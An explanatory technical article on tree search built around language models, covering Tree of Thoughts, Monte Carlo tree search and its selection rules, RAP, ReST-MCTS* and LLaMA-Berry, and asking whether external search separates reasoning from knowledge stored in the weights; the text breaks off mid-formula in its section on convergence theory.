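# Tree search outside a language model's weights, and whether it separates reasoning from stored knowledge

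## What it means to keep the search outside the weights

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Given a hard problem, it can write out a single line of reasoning from the question to an answer. It can also be one component of a larger system that performs tree search. In such a system, an ordinary program keeps a branching record of partial solutions, prompts the model for possible next steps and a rating of each, and selects which branch to extend. The idea of tree search goes back to work on problem solving in the 1950s.

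*Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025), a survey and design guide, argues that systems of this kind separate reasoning from the knowledge stored in the model, and that this makes them more flexible and easier to interpret. Judging that claim requires knowing which parts of the work the program takes over and which the model still does.

### Weights, tokens and chains of thought

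The weights of a language model are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input text into a prediction. Training sets these numbers, which store whatever the model has learned about chemistry, spelling or arithmetic. They normally stay fixed while people use the model, which is why Besta and colleagues speak of "static" knowledge.

The model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point it computes a probability for every token that could come next; the software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens is therefore a product,

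$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

in which every factor depends on what stands to its left and on nothing to its right.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. It helps because each step can build on the ones before it, but a bad early step also affects everything that follows. The software that appends tokens has no operation for deleting a step and going back. A model can write that an attempt has failed and start another, and some models do this often. But this only adds more text, which the model has to produce at the right moment, and later tokens still depend on text that includes the failed attempt. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives this limited recovery from early errors as a reason to add a search program.

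### A small search tree

The Game of 24 shows the difficulty on a small scale. A player gets four numbers and has to reach 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, used the game to test one of the early tree-search systems built on a language model, and one of their examples starts from 4, 9, 10 and 13. Every step replaces two numbers with one, so three steps complete a game. A few branches of the tree look like this:

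- Start: 4, 9, 10, 13
  - 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13, 13. Dead end.
  - 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4, 10.
    - 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8, 10. Dead end.
    - 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4, 6.
      - 4 × 6 = 24. Solved.

If a model has to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, a chain of thought that starts with "4 + 9" has failed after three symbols, because the remaining numbers, 10, 13 and 13, cannot be combined to make 24. Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-4's chains had already failed at the first step.

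In a tree search, the program stores the branches. Each node holds one state of the search, usually the problem and the steps so far, which Yao and colleagues write as $s=[x,z_1,\dots,z_i]$. The controller is the part of the program that maintains the tree and decides which node to extend next.

As the policy model, the language model receives the numbers left at a node and proposes next steps, including the arithmetic. As the evaluator, it receives a node and rates the chance of reaching 24 from there as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The controller in *Tree of Thoughts* samples each rating three times and keeps the five best nodes at each level. If the model rates 10, 13, 13 as impossible, the controller can drop that node and send the model the numbers from another one. The new request doesn't include the failed attempt, and the model doesn't have to write a retraction.

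The controller has almost no problem-solving skill, though. It can't check whether 10, 13 and 13 can make 24, so it acts on the model's ratings even when they are wrong. Yao and colleagues saw this in crosswords, where the evaluator sometimes rejected words in a correct grid. They suspect that gaps in GPT-4's stored knowledge of vocabulary caused these search errors. For example, GPT-4 labelled "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda".

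The Game of 24 is also unusually easy to enumerate. Counting both orders of subtraction and division, there are 36 possible first steps, then 18, then 6, which gives at most 3,888 complete games. An ordinary program could try them all without a language model. A mathematical proof or an essay plan has no such list of legal moves, so the model's ability to suggest a few sensible continuations matters much more there.

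### External and internal search

In external search, a program outside the network stores the search tree and directs the search. In internal search, the network itself searches, either in the text it writes or in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token.

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues built both external and internal search on a language model they had trained on chess and other board games. For external search, a controller ran Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the branches that have looked promising so far, and called the model at each new position. For internal search, they wrote search trees out as text and trained the model on them, so that a single call to the model produced the whole search, from the positions considered to the move chosen.

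Much of the work of playing a game can stay in the weights even when the search tree is outside them. Chess programs usually rely on a game engine to list the legal moves and update the board. For their external search, Schultz and colleagues had the language model do both, so the outside program kept the tree and its statistics while the network supplied the rules of the game.

Several common methods lie between a single chain of thought and a full tree search. They differ in what the outside program keeps and when it makes a choice.

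| Method | What the outside program keeps | When it chooses between lines of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | One growing text | Never |
| Majority voting | Several complete, independent chains | At the end, by taking the most common answer |
| Best-of-N | N complete, independent solutions and an evaluator's score for each | At the end, by taking the highest score |
| Tree search | Partial solutions, their scores and the links between them | During the solution, usually after each step |

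Majority voting and best-of-N already do some of the selection outside the weights, but only after the chains are finished. If 60 chains out of 100 fail at the first step, the program still runs all 60 to the end. A tree search can stop them early if the evaluator detects the failure.

A long chain of thought full of second attempts counts as internal search, even if it reads like a tree search. Besta and colleagues place QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, in this class. Its output contains backtracking and self-criticism, but no outside program controls them.

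Besta and colleagues call systems with external search explicit reasoning models and systems with internal search implicit ones. Another survey, *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), instead calls reasoning explicit when the model writes its steps in words and implicit when the steps stay hidden inside the network. QwQ's visible chain is therefore explicit by the second definition but implicit by the first. The terms "external" and "internal" avoid this confusion.

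### The claim

Besta and colleagues compare the two designs in a short passage. They say the structure of an implicit model's reasoning lies entirely in its weights, where nobody can disentangle or manipulate it. An explicit model adds a mechanism outside the weights. Their examples are LLaMA-Berry and Marco-o1, which use Monte Carlo tree search, and "potentially" OpenAI's o3, whose design OpenAI had not published. They say the external structure lets a system simulate, evaluate and refine solutions over repeated rounds, which helps it with problems unlike those in its training data. They also claim that "by separating reasoning from the static knowledge encoded in the weights", such models gain flexibility and interpretability, but they give no measurements of either in the passage.

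Yao and colleagues had already listed modularity among the benefits of their system, because the model, the size of a step, the way of proposing and rating steps, and the search algorithm could all vary independently. They also expected the system to be easier to interpret because its intermediate results are readable language.

Besta and colleagues note that training can turn explicit reasoning into implicit reasoning, which complicates their own distinction between the two. Their example is Journey Learning, which joins several branches of a search tree into one long chain and trains a model on such chains. The trained model can then write out explorations and corrections without a controller. Wei and colleagues likewise give tree search two roles, as a temporary aid on a single problem and as a source of training data that permanently changes the model.

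The weights are fixed only while the model is in use. Successive rounds of training can add search behaviour to them as well as facts, so it becomes hard to say that a given set of weights holds knowledge and no reasoning.

### Two earlier separations

Expert systems of the 1970s had a similar split, which was meant to bring much the same benefits. MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised doctors on antibiotics, kept its medical knowledge as if-then rules in a knowledge base. A separate inference engine chained these rules backwards from a question to the facts that would settle it. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that the designers wanted a program that people could understand and that could easily take in new knowledge.

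To test the split between MYCIN's engine and its medical knowledge, Bill van Melle set out in 1974 to replace the medical rules with fifteen rules for diagnosing a car horn, drawn from a Pontiac service manual. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* presents the result as support for the idea that the engine could work with a new knowledge base. However, the horn was a very simple case that left much of MYCIN's machinery for weighing evidence unused. The exercise also revealed medical assumptions in the code, which sometimes treated "organism" as another word for "cause".

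A more serious problem was that the knowledge base contained much of MYCIN's strategy. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes an attempt to teach medical students from the program's rules, which revealed that this strategy lay in the order of the rules and of the clauses within them. MYCIN could cite the rule behind a question it asked, but not explain why it looked into meningitis before establishing that an infection was bacterial.

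DeepMind's Go programs more closely resemble today's systems. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, in which a neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these numbers to look ahead. The complete program reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network alone, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. DeepMind then extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero. The AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), describes AlphaGo Zero's network as a representation of Go knowledge.

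Those two ratings don't quite separate knowledge from reasoning, because the bare network already carried the results of a great deal of earlier search. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing 29 million games against itself, with a search before every move, and training pushed the network to match the moves that the search selected. The bare network's rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the complete program with search that beat the European champion in 2015.

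Go also has rules that settle who has won a finished game. A system that reasons in ordinary language often has to rely on an evaluator that may be wrong.

### What there is to test

The claim that external search separates reasoning from stored knowledge has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the tree, the scores and the rule for choosing a node sit in a program that an engineer can open and edit, which is true of every external search by definition. In the strong version, the reasoning happens in the program and the weights contribute only facts. The Game of 24 counts against the strong version, because the proposals and the ratings both come from the weights. Evidence could settle several narrower claims that fall between the two.

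The simplest prediction is that, if simulating, evaluating and refining helps, tree search should beat majority voting and best-of-N when all of them use the same amount of compute. The size of its advantage must depend on the evaluator, because a controller that follows bad ratings will discard good branches.

A gain from search would not show that the search has to happen outside the weights unless external search also did better than a network that has learned to search internally, or offered something such a network can't. Success on unfamiliar problems alone won't distinguish the two, because Besta and colleagues credit reasoning models in general, including those that reason internally, with the ability to go beyond their training data.

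Testing flexibility requires van Melle's kind of test, in which someone replaces one part, leaves the others alone and checks whether the system still works. x1, the software that Besta and colleagues built to demonstrate their design, might not pass. Its policy model and evaluator are both retrained copies of the same Llama model, and the evaluator learns from completed searches, so the two may depend on each other even if they are stored in separate files.

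Interpretability is the hardest to define. It must mean more than readable steps, because an ordinary chain of thought has those too. A tree adds a record of the alternatives, the score of each and the order in which the controller explored them. A reader can then see that the program abandoned 10, 13, 13 because the model rated it "impossible", but the reasons for that rating are still in the weights.

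## How a search tree simulates, evaluates and refines reasoning steps

The controller in *Tree of Thoughts* deletes all but five nodes at each level of the search tree for the Game of 24. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, points out that this kind of search can't return to a node it has deleted, so it can't correct a wrong rating later.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can recover more easily from a misleading early score. It keeps its nodes, counts its visits to each one and revises their scores as results come in from further down the tree. Rémi Coulom introduced it for computer Go in 2006. In Go, the search alternates between two players, but the version for language models has no opponent and only looks for a good sequence of steps. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain this difference in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for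 LLM Reasoning*, an earlier survey from the same group as *When LLM Meets Tree Search*.

### One cycle of Monte Carlo tree search

A cycle has four phases, which the program repeats until it has used up its budget:

1. Selection: the program starts at the root, which holds the problem, and moves down one child at a time until it reaches a node without children.
2. Expansion: the policy model proposes a few next steps from that node, and the program stores each of them as a new child.
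3. Evaluation: the evaluator scores a new node. It may judge the partial solution as it stands, or the program may first have the model complete it in a rollout and then score the result.
4. Value backup: the program passes the score up the path to the root and updates the value and visit count of every node on the way.

Every cycle starts again from the root, so the search can backtrack without a separate command. When the scores in one branch fall, the next descent can take a different branch.

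Besta and colleagues describe the search as a set of operators, which are actions that read or change the tree. "Select", "generate", "evaluate" and "backpropagate" correspond to the four phases, and "refine" rewrites the text of an existing node. They define each operator only by its effect on the tree, so a language model may carry it out in one system and ordinary code in another.

During selection, the program has to divide its visits between steps that have scored well and steps it has hardly tried. For each child of the current node it computes

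$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N(\text{parent})}}{1+N(\text{child})}$$

and moves to the child with the highest total. The symbols have these meanings:

- $Q$ is the average of the scores that the program has obtained through this child so far.
- $P$, the prior, is the probability that the policy model assigned to the step before the search had explored it.
- $N(\text{parent})$ and $N(\text{child})$ are the numbers of visits to the current node and to the child.
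- $c$ is a constant that an engineer chooses. A larger $c$ sends more visits to steps that the search has seldom tried.

*Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) traces the rule, PUCT for short, to a 2011 paper by Rosin. AlphaGo and AlphaZero both used it, according to *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms* (2024).

Suppose that $c$ is 1 and the program has visited a node 9 times, so that the square root is 3. The node has three children:

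| Child | Q | P | Visits | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 × 3/7 = 0.21 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 × 3/3 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.15 | 0.65 |

The program goes to A. If the evaluator then scores a new node under A at 0.2, A's average drops to (6 × 0.6 + 0.2)/7 = 0.54, and its visit count rises to 7. With 10 visits to the parent, the totals are now 0.74 for A, 0.82 for B and 0.66 for C, so the program goes to B in the next cycle.

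The program did all of this arithmetic, but it supplied only $c$ and the visit counts. $Q$ came from the evaluator and $P$ from the policy model. If the evaluator's average for A had been 0.02 lower at the start, the program would have chosen B straight away.

An older rule, UCT, leaves out the prior:

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\text{parent})}{N(\text{child})}}$$

With the original numbers and $c=1$, UCT gives 1.21 for A, 1.45 for B and 1.98 for C, so the program would pick the step with the lowest probability under the policy model. The constant has a different scale in the two rules, and setting it to 0.1 here would put A first again. UCT also gives unvisited children an infinite score, so every child gets at least one visit, whereas PUCT may never visit a child with a very low prior.

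Even under UCT, the policy model shapes the search, because the program can only choose among steps the model has generated. Sharon notes that the number of possible next steps grows exponentially with their length, so the program has to work with a small sample. Some systems generate each candidate separately. Others prompt the model for a list of, for example, five options, which takes less compute but tends to produce variations on the same few ideas.

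For a language model, the prior is easiest to define when each node adds a single token. *Crystal Structure Generation with Autoregressive Large Language Modeling* (2023) describes a system like this that writes text representations of crystals and uses the model's next-token probability as $P$. *Scattered Forest Search* (2024), on writing code, derives the prior from the combined probabilities of many tokens. The product of these probabilities shrinks as the number of tokens grows. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.12, and forty have 0.015, so a search that uses raw products favours short steps over long ones of the same quality. Sharon recommends correcting for length when a program builds path costs from these probabilities.

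### What a node holds

In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues distinguish nodes that hold a partial trace, nodes that hold a state and an action, and nodes that hold a whole solution.

A partial trace contains the problem and all the steps so far, so the evaluator can check how the solution reached its present point and may detect an early error. But the trace gets longer with every step and takes more compute to process. The tree can also contain the same position several times. In the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player can compute 13 − 9 and then 10 − 4, or do the subtractions in the opposite order. Both traces leave 4 and 6, but the program stores them as separate nodes and may explore both.

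A state-and-action node describes the current situation and the step that led to it. For the Game of 24, the state would be the remaining numbers. The evaluator has less text to process and only one step to assess. But any error in the description of the state carries over to every node below it, and the evaluator can't check the earlier steps to find it. These nodes work better for problems whose state can be described briefly, such as the positions of a few blocks, than for a half-written essay, whose state includes nearly all of its text.

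In principle, a program could merge nodes that describe the same state. Sharon considers this an open problem for language models, because two differently worded texts can describe the same situation. Even in games, where comparing positions is easy, programs in the style of DeepMind's MuZero usually keep duplicate nodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a plain tree makes backup simpler and keeps visit counts consistent.

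When each node holds a whole solution, the evaluator always has a final answer to score. The tree has fewer nodes, but each one takes as much compute as a complete attempt, and a low score doesn't identify which step went wrong.

The size of a step also affects how deep the tree must be. A 300-token solution takes 300 levels if each node adds one token, but only 10 if each node adds 30. Besta and colleagues say an advantage of single-token steps is that the program can use the model's uncertainty about each token. They associate larger steps with less computation, simpler training data and better interpretability.

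### Average and maximum backup

The worked example used average backup, which sets a node's value to the mean of the scores below it. Maximum backup uses the best of those scores instead.

Suppose the evaluator scores four continuations of one step at 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and four continuations of another at 0.5 each. Average backup gives the two steps values of 0.3 and 0.5, so the second ranks higher. Maximum backup gives them values of 0.9 and 0.5, so the first ranks higher.

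Whether maximum or average backup is better depends on how reliable the 0.9 score is. If it comes from a reliable check, the three failures don't matter, because the program needs only one good continuation. If it comes from an evaluator that makes mistakes, the score may be wrong, and maximum backup would keep sending the search back to that continuation. The more continuations the evaluator scores, the more likely such a mistake becomes. Averaging reduces the effect of a single wrong score, but it can also hide one good continuation among many bad ones.

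Some designs mix the two. MCTSr, a 2024 system for mathematics, combines a node's current value with that of its best child. Another design averages the rewards along each path and gives the node the highest average. If one path has rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 and another has 0.7 and 0.7, the averages are 0.6 and 0.7, so the node gets 0.7. Averaging keeps a long solution from scoring higher just because it has more steps.

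### Program and network in three designs

Besta and colleagues say external search can simulate, evaluate and refine solutions. Three designs each focus on one of these abilities. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) presented RAP, in which the language model simulates the results of its own steps. In *ReST-MCTS*, Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024) trained a network to evaluate partial solutions. In *LLaMA-Berry*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a tree from successive revisions.

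In all three, ordinary code stores the tree, counts the visits, applies a UCT-style selection rule and backs up the values. The rest of the work falls to different parts:

| | RAP, on block puzzles | ReST-MCTS* | LLaMA-Berry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of a node | Positions of the blocks | Problem and steps so far | A whole solution |
| Further work in ordinary code | Lists legal moves, updates the positions, counts the goals reached | Stops the search when a value is high enough | Turns comparisons into a ranking |
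| Work of the language model | Predicts the effect of a move, supplies its probability | Writes steps, gives advice, judges whether the solution is finished | Criticises and rewrites solutions |
| Work of a separately trained network | None | Estimates the value of a partial solution | Compares two solutions |

### Simulation in RAP

Blocksworld is a planning puzzle in which a hand moves blocks between stacks, one at a time, until they match a goal such as "the orange block is on top of the red block". A chain of thought for this puzzle usually lists the moves but not where the blocks are after each one. Hao and colleagues thought this explained many failures, since the model can easily propose a move that earlier moves have made impossible. RAP therefore writes out the state after every move.

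For each node, code lists the legal moves. To try a move, such as picking up the brown block, the program sends the language model the current state and the move. The model outputs the changes: the hand was empty and now holds the brown block, and the block is no longer on the table. Code then deletes the outdated facts from the state and adds the new ones. In a rollout, the program repeats this until it reaches the goal or a depth limit, each time choosing the move with the highest immediate reward.

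The reward has two parts. One is the log probability that the language model gives to the move, which Hao and colleagues describe as the model's "instinct". The other is the number of goal conditions that the new state satisfies.

With LLaMA-33B, a model from early 2023, and 20 cycles per puzzle, RAP solved all the puzzles that need two moves, 88% of those that need four and 42% of those that need six. The same model using a chain of thought instead solved 17%, 2% and none. GPT-4, a much stronger model, solved 50%, 63% and 40% with a chain of thought.

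Long plans remained difficult even with search. One test used a larger set of puzzles, the newer Llama-2 70B, and example solutions that didn't match the length of the test puzzle. Ten cycles of RAP solved 76% of the four-move puzzles but only 9% of the twelve-move ones.

Hao and colleagues also tested RAP with different parts of the reward switched on. With no reward at all, it solved 2% of the problems. It solved 46% using only the model's probability for the move, 21% using only the count of goals, and 14% using only the model's own judgement of whether a step was correct. Using the move probability and the count of goals together, it solved 88%. A good part of the result thus came from the count of goals, a rule that engineers wrote for this puzzle. Most reasoning problems have no such measure of progress.

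RAP relies less on code for mathematics. Each state holds the quantities worked out so far, and each action is a sub-question such as "How old is Mohamed?" The language model writes the sub-question, answers it several times and rates its helpfulness. The program combines that rating with the share of answers that agree. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, RAP reached 48.6% accuracy with ten cycles, compared with 46.8% for a majority vote over ten chains. Voting among the answers from RAP's cycles raised its accuracy to 51.6%. Each cycle calls the model many more times than a chain does, so these figures don't compare the methods at equal compute.

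Storing states also makes a puzzle's final moves easy for the model. After two moves of a six-move puzzle, for example, the program can present the current state as a new four-move puzzle, without mentioning the first two moves.

The outside program lets RAP compare many imagined futures, but the language model predicts what happens in each one from what its weights encode about how blocks behave. RAP never checks these predictions against real blocks or a simulator while it searches. If the model wrongly predicts that a block has nothing on top of it, the code will treat moving that block as legal and continue the search from the mistaken state.

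### Evaluation in ReST-MCTS*

Judging a partial solution with a rollout can take a lot of computation, because the model has to write the rest of the solution. ReST-MCTS* relies mainly on a value model, a second network that takes a problem and the steps so far as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The number should reflect both whether the steps are correct and how far they have progressed toward a solution.

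Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues define the target value after step $k$ as

$$v_k=\max(v_{k-1}+w_k,\,0),\qquad w_k=\frac{1-v_{k-1}}{m_k+1}\,(1-2r_k),$$

starting from $v_0=0$. Here $m_k$ is the number of further steps needed to reach the right answer, and $r_k$ is 0 for a correct step and 1 for a wrong one. In a correct solution of three steps, the value rises from 1/3 to 2/3 and then to 1. If the third step contains a miscalculation, one more step is still necessary, so $m_3$ is 1. The step then changes the value by −(1/3)/2 = −1/6, and the partial solution ends up at 0.5.

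On this scale, a solution with two good steps and one bad step (0.5) ranks above a solution with a single good step (0.33). This does little harm during selection, where the program compares children of the same node. But if no solution passes the stopping threshold, the program returns the node with the highest value in the whole tree, and that node may contain a known kind of error.

When the program selects a node whose value is at least the threshold of 0.9, it returns the node's text as the solution. Otherwise it prompts the language model to judge whether the solution has reached a conclusion. The program needs this check because the value model doesn't reliably show when a solution has reached a wrong conclusion, and extending such a solution could waste cycles. If the solution is unfinished, the language model generates advice for the next step and then writes three candidates, which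 the value model scores.

The program also explores up to two steps beyond the best candidate, then sets the candidate's value to the average of its own score and the highest value found. A candidate at 0.6 that leads to a node at 0.8 therefore gets 0.7. Backup then sets each parent's value to the average of its children's values, weighted by visits.

To obtain target values without human labelling, Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers and counted a step as correct if any continuation in the search tree reached the correct answer. For science problems, they started from written solutions. To get examples of wrong steps, they had a weak model continue those solutions and assumed that whatever it wrote was incorrect. Some of the training labels are therefore probably wrong.

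On about 14,000 held-out examples from the same data, the first version of the value model came within 0.1 of the target 69.3% of the time. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues call this reliable in most situations. In the worked example, though, A and B were only 0.01 apart, so an error of 0.1 in either value could have reversed the choice. Repeated visits average out some random errors, but they can't correct a value model that consistently scores a certain kind of mistake too high.

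The search results also varied with how much training the networks had received. After one round of training, ReST-MCTS* did not beat majority voting at every token budget on MATH, a set of competition problems. After further rounds, which improved both the policy model and the value model, it reached 48.5%, against 42.5% for voting. In a separate comparison under the system's basic settings, it took 108 seconds per question and got 41.5% right, while voting took 41 seconds and got 37.0%. These 2024 experiments trained models with about six to eight billion parameters, so they are better evidence of how the method works than of how much current models would gain from it.

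### Refinement in LLaMA-Berry

RAP and ReST-MCTS* build a solution step by step, whereas LLaMA-Berry starts with a complete solution and tries to improve it. To expand a node, the language model critiques the solution, pointing out errors in calculation or logic, and then rewrites it using the critique. The new version becomes a child of the old one.

Earlier methods such as Self-Refine (2023) had models criticise and rewrite their own work, but in a single sequence of revisions. A mistaken critique could make the next version worse, and all later versions would start from it. LLaMA-Berry keeps the older version in the tree, so the program can return to it and try a different revision. The program stops expanding a solution only when that solution has reached a set number of children and at least one of them scores higher than it does.

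Zhang, Wu and colleagues generated the solutions with Llama-3.1-8B, without training it further. To evaluate these solutions, they trained a smaller, two-billion-parameter model to predict whether one solution is better than another. They preferred comparisons to absolute scores because what counts as a good score varies between problems.

Code turns the comparisons into values. If solution 1 beats solution 2 and solution 2 beats solution 3, the program also records that 1 beats 3. It then ranks all the solutions by their number of wins, an idea taken from the Borda count in voting, and uses the comparison model's probabilities to break ties. With $n$ solutions, the one in place $k$ gets the score

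$$1-\frac{k-1}{n-1}.$$

Five solutions thus score 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The program combines this score with a second one based only on comparisons with neighbours in the tree. In the backup phase, it moves the parent's value partway towards its new child's value.

Even if all five solutions are wrong, the least bad still gets a ranking score of 1, so the program can't use the score to tell whether it has found a correct answer. ReST-MCTS* can stop when a value passes 0.9, but LLaMA-Berry runs for a fixed number of rollouts. The assumption about chains of wins can also fail, since a comparison model may rank solution 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1.

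On OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B solved 15.4% with one chain and 24.8% with a majority vote over eight. LLaMA-Berry reached 47.2% with 8 rollouts and 55.1% with 16. The vote is a weak comparison because LLaMA-Berry also had a second trained network to help it choose and wrote a critique before each revision. The result still shows that an unchanged language model could produce much better solutions than its first attempts. The program kept all the versions and applied a rule for choosing among them, while the language model found and repaired the errors.

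### Four ways to score a node

The three designs use several kinds of evaluator. The choice of evaluator matters for separating reasoning from knowledge, because an evaluator can be anything from the policy model itself to code with no learned weights.

Self-rating is the easiest evaluation method to set up. The program can prompt the model with "Is this reasoning step correct?" and use the model's probability of answering "Yes" as the score, as RAP does in some of its tasks. This requires no training data and works on any subject, but it assumes that the model can detect errors it could not avoid making. If a fact is missing from the weights, the model lacks it both when proposing a step and when rating that step.

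A separately trained evaluator can do better than self-rating, at least on the material it has learned from. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues ran the same search with different evaluators on questions from SciBench, a set of university science problems. Replacing self-rating with their value model raised accuracy from 20.2% to 22.9% for the language model GLM4 and from 13.7% to 20.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

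A trained evaluator can be a process reward model (PRM), which scores individual steps, an outcome reward model, which scores only the final answer, or a value model, which estimates where a partial solution will lead. Wei and colleagues point out that human labels for individual steps are expensive and that automatic labelling has mostly been limited to narrow fields such as mathematics. How far a PRM's scores can be trusted is a separate question.

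A program can score a partial solution without a trained evaluator by having the model complete it several times and measuring how many of these rollouts agree. rStar, a 2024 system for mathematics, scores finished solutions in this way. Voting requires several completions per node and only works if answers are short enough to compare. Because the score measures consistency rather than correctness, a wrong answer gets 0.8 if the model makes the same error in eight rollouts out of ten.

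Exact checks avoid this problem because their scores don't depend on a network's estimate. PG-TD and RethinkMCTS, two systems that write computer code, run the generated program on test cases and use the results as scores. RethinkMCTS also turns the failures into written feedback, which the language model uses to revise its reasoning. A program that passes may still fail on an input that the tests don't cover. In mathematics, proof checkers can serve the same purpose as the tests.

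Some checks work before a solution is complete. In the Game of 24, for example, a few lines of code can reject any branch that divides by zero. Sharon adds that engineers usually have to write such tools for each new field. However, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp showed in 2025 that language models can write scoring functions for planning problems. The knowledge in such a function comes from the model's weights, but an engineer can read, test and correct the function like any other code.

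Many systems combine several evaluators. AlphaLLM, from 2024, uses a weighted sum of a value estimate, a step score and an outcome score. RethinkMCTS supplements its test results with self-rating. Combining evaluators gives the program some guidance when one is uninformative, but someone has to choose the weights, and a bad evaluator with a large weight can override a good one.

### Current settings

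In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues list typical settings for four kinds of task:

| Task | Node | Evaluator | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and logic | Partial trace or whole solution | Trained step scores, comparisons or self-critique | Average or sum |
| Writing code | A complete block or function | Running tests, with written feedback | Maximum |
| Answering from retrieved documents | A search for documents, then reasoning steps | Mixed scores for steps and outcomes | Minimum |
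| Agents acting in an environment | State and action | Success, progress and cost together | Maximum of path averages |

The minimum in the third row scores an argument by its weakest step, since one false document can undermine a conclusion however good the rest of the reasoning is. For mathematics, Wei and colleagues give a usual range of 16 to 128 rollouts and a depth of 8 to 20 steps. Code needs 16 to 64 rollouts.

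They also recommend spending roughly 20–30% of the computation on evaluation. A more careful evaluator makes fewer mistakes than a quick self-rating, but it leaves less computation for a wide search of the tree.

Sharon finds that designers tend to use simpler methods, such as keeping the best few nodes at each level, when a solution takes only three to five steps and code can check the answer. For programming and long plans, where an early mistake may not show until many steps later, they turn to MCTS or to depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another.

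## What theory says about search guided by an imperfect evaluator

If an evaluator never made a mistake, almost any controller would work. MCTS and the simpler methods differ mainly in how well they recover from wrong scores, and there are some proofs about the limits of that recovery.

### The ideal value of a partial solution

The ideal value of a node is 1 if at least one continuation leads to a correct solution, and 0 if none does:

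$$V^*(s)=\max_{c}\ r(s,c).$$

Here $c$ runs over all possible continuations of the node $s$, and $r$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. In the Game of 24, the ideal value is 1 for the node with 4, 4 and 10 left and 0 for the node with 10, 13 and 13 left.

With exact ideal values, a controller would need no visit counts, rollouts or value backup. It could discard every new node with a value of 0, extend any node with a value of 1, and never undo a step it had kept. But most of the reasoning would then happen in the evaluator, whose score for the starting position would be enough to determine whether the problem has a solution.

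Many trained evaluators instead estimate the probability that the policy model will finish the solution correctly from this point. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues distinguish this average value from the ideal one in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025). The average value depends on the model as well as the problem. A node can have an ideal value of 1 and an average value of one in a million if a correct continuation exists but the model hardly ever writes it. Computing the average value exactly is usually intractable, so developers train a network on rollout results to predict it.

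### The convergence guarantee for UCT

In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006) proved that under UCT, the selection rule without a prior, the probability of choosing a wrong first move falls to zero as the number of simulations $n$ grows. The bias in the estimated value of the root shrinks at a rate of $\log(n)/n$. UCT treats each node as a row of slot machines, one for each possible move, whose average payouts a gambler has to learn by playing. The bonus for a neglected move keeps growing slowly, so the program keeps returning to every move.

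Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, traced a gap in the proof to an independence condition. The condition doesn't hold because the results at a node depend on choices further down the tree, and those choices depend on earlier results. They proved convergence for a corrected rule, in which the bonus grows with the fourth root of the parent's visit count instead of the square root of its logarithm. AlphaGo Zero's PUCT rule has a bonus of a similar form. The corrected proof assumes that each move has one certain outcome. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) credits Cömer and colleagues with extending it in 2025 to moves with random outcomes.

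The 2006 theorem assumes a maximum depth and rewards between fixed limits, both of which an engineer can arrange. It also assumes that every state has a fixed set of moves and that a simulator returns the right next state and reward for any move. These last two assumptions usually fail when a language model is part of the search.

ReST-MCTS*, for example, stores three sampled steps at a node. At best, UCT will find the best of the three, and if all three are wrong, it will end up with a wrong one. Sharon points out that expanding a node twice can produce different steps, whereas most proofs that a search will find a solution if one exists assume that the steps stay the same. The convergence proofs for MCTS also assume that scores settle down with repeated sampling, which may not happen if the distribution of the model's outputs changes during the search.

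If a learned evaluator supplies the rewards, the theorem is about the evaluator's scores. With more simulations, the program becomes more certain which step has the highest average score, whether or not that step is correct. In the corrected analysis by Shah and colleagues, scores at the bottom of the tree that are wrong by up to $\varepsilon_0$ lead to an error at the root of

$$\delta\varepsilon_0+O(n^{-1/2}),$$

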